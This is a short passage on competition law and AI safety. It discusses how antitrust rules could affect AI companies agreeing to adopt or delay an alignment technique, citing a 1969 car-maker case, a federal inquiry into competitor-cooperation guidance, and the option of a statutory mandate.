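Competition law can also help a safety technique spread. The 1969 case against the car makers concerned an alleged agreement to hold back safety technology, and AI companies that secretly agreed to ignore an alignment solution could face a similar suit. Authorities therefore need to permit agreements to adopt a safeguard while still punishing agreements to delay one. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could use it to say which safety agreements they would accept. Congress has granted a narrow exemption before, in a 2015 law letting companies share information about cyber threats.

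A statute requiring the technique would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Felstead thought in June that Congress was unlikely to act soon. December's bills make a mandate more plausible, but until one passes, the companies most willing to commit to the technique will need legal advice on what they may promise one another.
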